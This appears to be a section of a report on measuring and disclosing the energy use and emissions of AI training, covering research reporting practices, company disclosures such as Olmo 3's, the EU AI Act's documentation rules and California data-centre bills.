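Requiring every paper to report its emissions could also produce numbers that look more exact than they are. Henderson and colleagues report that their own experiments used 24.344 kilowatt-hours and produced 8.021 kilograms of emissions, though their method applies an average PUE to all data centres. Some published results cannot be right, such as the energy savings of "up to 115%" mentioned in *A Systematic Review of Green AI*, because a method that saved more than 100 per cent would have to generate electricity.

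Emissions are harder to estimate for researchers who use a commercial language model, because they usually know only how many tokens they bought. McGinness and colleagues want every submitted paper to state its total emissions, so they offer a formula for this case. It assumes two operations per weight for each token, about 50 billion active weights for a leading model, and 6.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour. On these assumptions, processing 210 billion tokens emits about 1.2 tonnes.

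That is far more arithmetic per kilowatt-hour than large training runs achieve. The earlier estimate of 97 gigawatt-hours for a run of 10²⁶ operations works out to about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour, and at that rate processing the same tokens would emit roughly 8 tonnes. McGinness and colleagues offer the formula only as an order-of-magnitude guide, so a paper that uses it should round its result accordingly. Papers should also give the number of tokens and name the model, so that others can repeat the calculation when better data appear.

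### Failed runs and honest authors

Patterson and colleagues warn that nobody can verify what a paper says about preliminary work. In their experience with computer benchmarks, people exaggerate less when they must publish enough detail for others to repeat the result. Readers can repeat a final training run but not months of abandoned experiments, so they suggest reporting the final run in detail and perhaps estimating the rest with a rule of thumb.

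No rule for estimating total computing from the final runs seems reliable so far. For Olmo 3, the total was 5.6 times the computing in the final runs, while for an earlier series of models from the same institute it was about two times. For architecture search, reporting only the final run would also leave out the search itself. Search programs can at least record every candidate and its training time automatically, and publishing that record would let others check whether the total is plausible.

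Verifying reported energy use matters more when it affects whether papers are accepted. If two teams did the same work as Olmo 3's developers, but only one included development in its reported energy use, the other would appear 5.6 times as efficient. Reviewers who rewarded low figures would favour the less honest team. When reporting has no effect on acceptance, as at CVPR, the honest team is not disadvantaged.

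### Large experiments that are worth their energy

Judging papers by their energy use could also discourage useful research. Henderson and colleagues argue that nobody can predict which paper will lead to a breakthrough, and that one breakthrough might reduce emissions by more than all their recommendations. That argument could be used to justify almost any experiment, but some concrete cases support it. For example, a reviewer who ranked papers by energy use would have put the benchmark NAS-Bench-101 near the bottom, even though it saves other researchers from having to do some of their own training.

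Releasing a trained model can have the same effect, so *Green AI* counts it as a success for efficiency even if the training took a lot of computation. Henderson and colleagues ask researchers to consider how much energy others will use to reproduce a result if its code is not released.

McGinness and colleagues admit that a standard based on emissions might also penalise researchers for working in countries with dirtier electricity or having access only to older, less efficient chips. Counting operations would avoid this, but it would miss much of the energy used by work that relies on ordinary processors or large amounts of memory.

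Reviewers can credit a paper for efficiency without penalising papers that use a lot of computation. Schwartz and colleagues ask reviewers to value a method that matches the best accuracy with less computation, even though it sets no record. In 2021, two language-processing conferences, EACL and NAACL, created "Efficient and Green" tracks for such work.

Even then, which algorithm is most efficient can depend on the test. Henderson and colleagues compared four algorithms that learn to play video games, and none was the most efficient at both games they tried. People need such measurements to choose an algorithm that uses less energy. For one of the games, the researchers calculated that if 235 students each ran an algorithm five times for homework, choosing PPO over DQN would save the class 888 kilowatt-hours, with similar scores. That is about a month's electricity for an American home.

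## What do AI companies disclose, and what does the law require?

Most leading AI companies do not publish how much electricity they used to train their models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has been able to fine companies that fail to document this electricity use, but the documents go to regulators, not the public. California's new reporting law covers whole data centres instead of individual models. A non-profit institute has published the most complete account of a single project.

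### The rise and fall of disclosure

Luccioni and colleagues checked 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. They counted a disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy use or emissions, and as indirect if outsiders could estimate them from other published information.

From 2010 to 2018 no developer in the sample gave a direct figure, but 17 per cent of models came with enough information to estimate one. Disclosure improved after 2019, and direct figures peaked in 2022, at 10 per cent of that year's models. Companies then began treating their models as commercial products and published less about them. By the first quarter of 2025 most new models again came with no usable information.

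The indirect category is generous to developers because it includes any model with public weights. Someone who downloads the weights can measure how much electricity the model uses to answer a question, but not how much its training used.

Companies disclose even less about the models people use most. In May 2025, on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many language models, 84 per cent of the tokens went through models with no disclosure and 2 per cent through models with a direct figure. Only one of the 20 most popular models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had a direct figure. OpenRouter's customers are not typical users, but people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly also use models without published training figures.

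Disclosures since then have been few. Anthropic's statement in December 2026 about the number of operations behind its models included no electricity figure.

### What the published figures include

Two companies can report very different emissions for the same work if they count different things. Morrison and colleagues published each part of Olmo 3's emissions separately, which shows how much this matters. The first row below is calculated by removing their allowances for other equipment and cooling.

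| What the figure includes | CO2e (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Final training runs, GPUs only | 310 |
| Final runs, with the rest of the servers and the data centre | 647 |
| Plus experiments and failed runs | 3,404 |
| Plus generating artificial training data | 4,079 |
| Plus making the hardware | 4,251 |

The last figure is almost 14 times the first, and a developer could truthfully call either one the emissions from building Olmo 3.

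Other developers report only the items near the top of this table. According to Morrison and colleagues, Meta's reports on its Llama models, Google's report on Gemma and the earlier Olmo reports cover only the final runs. Leaving out development affects the estimates far more than Meta's assumption that its GPUs always ran at full power, which probably makes that part of its estimate slightly too high. The GPUs in Olmo 3's final runs averaged about 630 watts, against a rating of 700.

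| Disclosure | What it covers | What it leaves out or hides |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Final training runs | Development; the method for carbon intensity changed between releases |
| Gemma (Google) | Pretraining, as one total for several models | Later training stages, development, figures for each model |
| BLOOM (open research project) | Final run, idle computers, hardware manufacture | Most development work |
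| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute) | All training stages, development, artificial data, hardware | Answering users' requests |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | Training and 18 months of use | Any split between the two |
| Gemini prompt (Google) | Answering one typical text question | Training |

Mistral's and Google's disclosures measure different things from the others. Mistral's 2025 life-cycle study combines training with use, so it can't be compared with Meta's reports. Google reported in 2025 that a median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours and emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. That works out to 0.125 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, far below the American average, because Google subtracts the clean electricity it buys. The figures therefore don't show how much the local power stations emitted.

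Disclosures that cover only pretraining, as Google's did for Gemma, leave out a growing share of the energy used in training. The last training stages of the larger Olmo 3 model used 17 times as much electricity for the version that reasons at length as for the ordinary one. In the reasoning version, those stages still added only about 6 per cent to the electricity used for the final runs. Including experiments, reinforcement learning took 17 per cent of the project's GPU-hours.

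Emissions from making hardware are the least certain part of any carbon total. GPU manufacturers do not publish theirs, so even the Olmo 3 figure of 172 tonnes is a rough estimate.

Developers should also publish electricity and emissions together so that readers can check one against the other. Luccioni and colleagues list the first Llama 7B at 356 megawatt-hours of electricity and 14 tonnes of emissions. That would require electricity about ten times as clean as the American average, so one of the figures probably has a misplaced decimal point. Readers can't do the same check for Gemma, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, because the table gives their emissions but not their electricity use.

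### The European duty to document energy use

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to keep technical documentation. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can competently do a wide range of tasks. The act's *Annex XI* lists what every provider must record, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", including the computing used for training, the training time and the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption.

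A provider that doesn't know its model's energy consumption may estimate it from the computing used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. An outsider's estimate of this kind can be off by a factor of two or more, but a provider's should be much more accurate because it knows which chips it used and for how long.

"Energy consumption of the model" could mean the energy used in the final training run alone or in all the development behind it. For Olmo 3, counting all development would give more than five times as many GPU-hours as counting only the final run.

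Providers of open-source models do not have to keep this documentation unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states this exemption, which covers the developers who already tend to publish the most.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a *Model Documentation Form* for the required information, including energy use. Under the form's terms, the Commission's AI Office may request particular items for itself or for national authorities, but only those strictly necessary for their work. Officials must then protect the answers as confidential information and trade secrets, and the procedure does not give researchers or customers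 the energy figure.

### The dispute over missing data

The Code also lets some companies omit the energy figure. In October 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman that the Code's exemption for missing energy data violates the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* that he argued the exemption makes the duty unenforceable.

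His argument seems stronger. The Act already allows an estimate when measurements are missing, and a company that trained a model must know roughly how much computing it paid for. An exemption would make sense only for details such as the data centre's overhead, and a provider could use typical values for those.

The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend parts of it. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to justify that position, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She closed the inquiry on 8 October (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). An ombudsman can urge the Commission to act but can't rewrite the Code.

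Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, takes them as a sign that the Office expects companies to have their documentation ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could matter for figures that outsiders cannot check.

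More detailed rules may follow. The Commission has ordered a study of how to measure the energy used to develop, train and run AI, and has consulted on it. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the results could support an energy and emissions label for AI, which would be the first part of this system meant for the public.

### Data centres, California and international standards

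Other laws cover the electricity that buildings use. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires larger data centres to report their energy and water use, and operators may soon have to report more, according to *The EU will force data centers to disclose how much water* (Hale, 2026). Reporting to the authorities does not guarantee publication here either. In July 2026, the European Ombudsman listed a case about the Commission's refusal to release documents on data centres' energy and water consumption.

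California came closest to requiring public figures for individual models. An early version of its bill AB 222 would have made developers calculate the total megawatt-hours "used to develop the covered model" and publish the result on their websites. The page would have had to be free and understandable to an ordinary person, according to the California Assembly's *AB 222* analysis. By July 2025 the bill dealt with data-centre efficiency and electricity costs instead, and a committee shelved it that August, according to CalMatters' *AB 222* (2025). The legislature ended its session on 31 August 2026, so the bill appears to be dead.

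Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had more success with AB 1577, which requires data-centre owners to report energy consumption to the state's Energy Commission and to the local agencies that issue building permits. The bill also limits what those agencies may disclose, according to a June analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, *AB 1577* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 21 September 2026. He had vetoed earlier data-centre bills, and CalMatters' *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) links his change of course to a growing public backlash.

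| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Covers a model's training energy? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act documentation | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Yes | No |
| EU data-centre reporting | In force; may expand | No | Partly |
| California AB 222, early version | Never passed | Yes | Yes |
| California AB 1577 | Signed; normally takes effect in January 2027 | No | Restricted |
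| ISO/IEC standards for AI's footprint | In preparation | Not settled | Voluntary |

International standards do not yet fill the gap. Wang and colleagues found that neither the United Nations climate panel's guidelines for national emissions inventories nor the general standards for life-cycle studies cover AI training. One published method, Software Carbon Intensity, measures emissions per unit of work a program does, such as answering a request, but it was not designed to account for a training run. Luccioni and colleagues expect formal standards to take years. They want those standards to require companies to report gross emissions, so that companies cannot make their AI look cleaner by buying renewable energy certificates.

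### Reasons for withholding figures

Companies often justify secrecy by citing competition, according to Luccioni and colleagues. The concern has some basis, because a rival who knew how many megawatt-hours a training run used could estimate the number of operations to within a factor of about two, and therefore roughly how much the company had invested in the model.

Luccioni and colleagues reply that food companies compete while listing their ingredients. The comparison only partly works, because an energy total is a quantity and ingredient labels don't give the recipe's quantities. Meta's published emissions for several generations of Llama are a better answer. A company that wants to keep figures for individual runs private can also publish one total for a family of models, as Google did for Gemma. Competition doesn't justify withholding figures from a regulator who must keep them secret.

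Morrison and colleagues offer Olmo 3 as a counterexample to the objection that full accounting is impractical. Its development involved six stages of training, several versions and many experiments. Although they rented their data centre, they obtained its overhead and carbon intensity from the operator and the local electricity company. This also weakens the case for the Code's exemption, although a small customer of a large cloud company might have less success. For developers who cannot manage a full account, Morrison and colleagues suggest reporting the ratio of computing used in development to that used in the final run.

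In California, technology groups have argued that regulating data centres could cost the state jobs. Explaining his earlier veto of a reporting requirement, Newsom said he was reluctant to act "without understanding the full impact on businesses and the consumers of their technology" (CalMatters, 2025). AB 222 also contained efficiency standards, and the concern about jobs is a more plausible objection to those than to disclosure. Uncertainty about the effects of data centres is, if anything, a reason to collect data on them.

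Companies may also fear that people will misuse their figures. Luccioni and colleagues think that exaggerated estimates damage developers' reputations and make them more secretive, which leaves the public more reliant on guesswork. The 284-tonne estimate shows how this cycle starts, because Google had published neither the energy its search used nor the power its chips drew.

### Whether these rules would have prevented the 2019 error

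None of the rules now in force would have prevented Strubell and colleagues from overestimating the emissions of the Evolved Transformer search. The AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market, but the search produced an architecture for machine translation. Even if Google had documented the search's energy use, Strubell and colleagues could not have seen the records.

Public figures for Google's data centre in Georgia would have improved the estimate a little. Using that building's actual overhead instead of the average lowers the estimate from 284 tonnes to 198, but the mistakes about the size of the network and the number of chips would have remained.

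The early version of AB 222 could have prevented the error, because the energy used to develop a model should include any search for its design. Strubell and colleagues would have found about 7.5 megawatt-hours for the main search, or several times that with the trial searches, instead of calculating 656 megawatt-hours. But the bill applied only to certain models, which might not have included an experimental translation model.

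To keep journalists from presenting the search as the training of one model, Google would have had to publish separate figures for the search (7,500 kilowatt-hours) and for training the network it found (30 kilowatt-hours). A single total for development would not have shown the difference.
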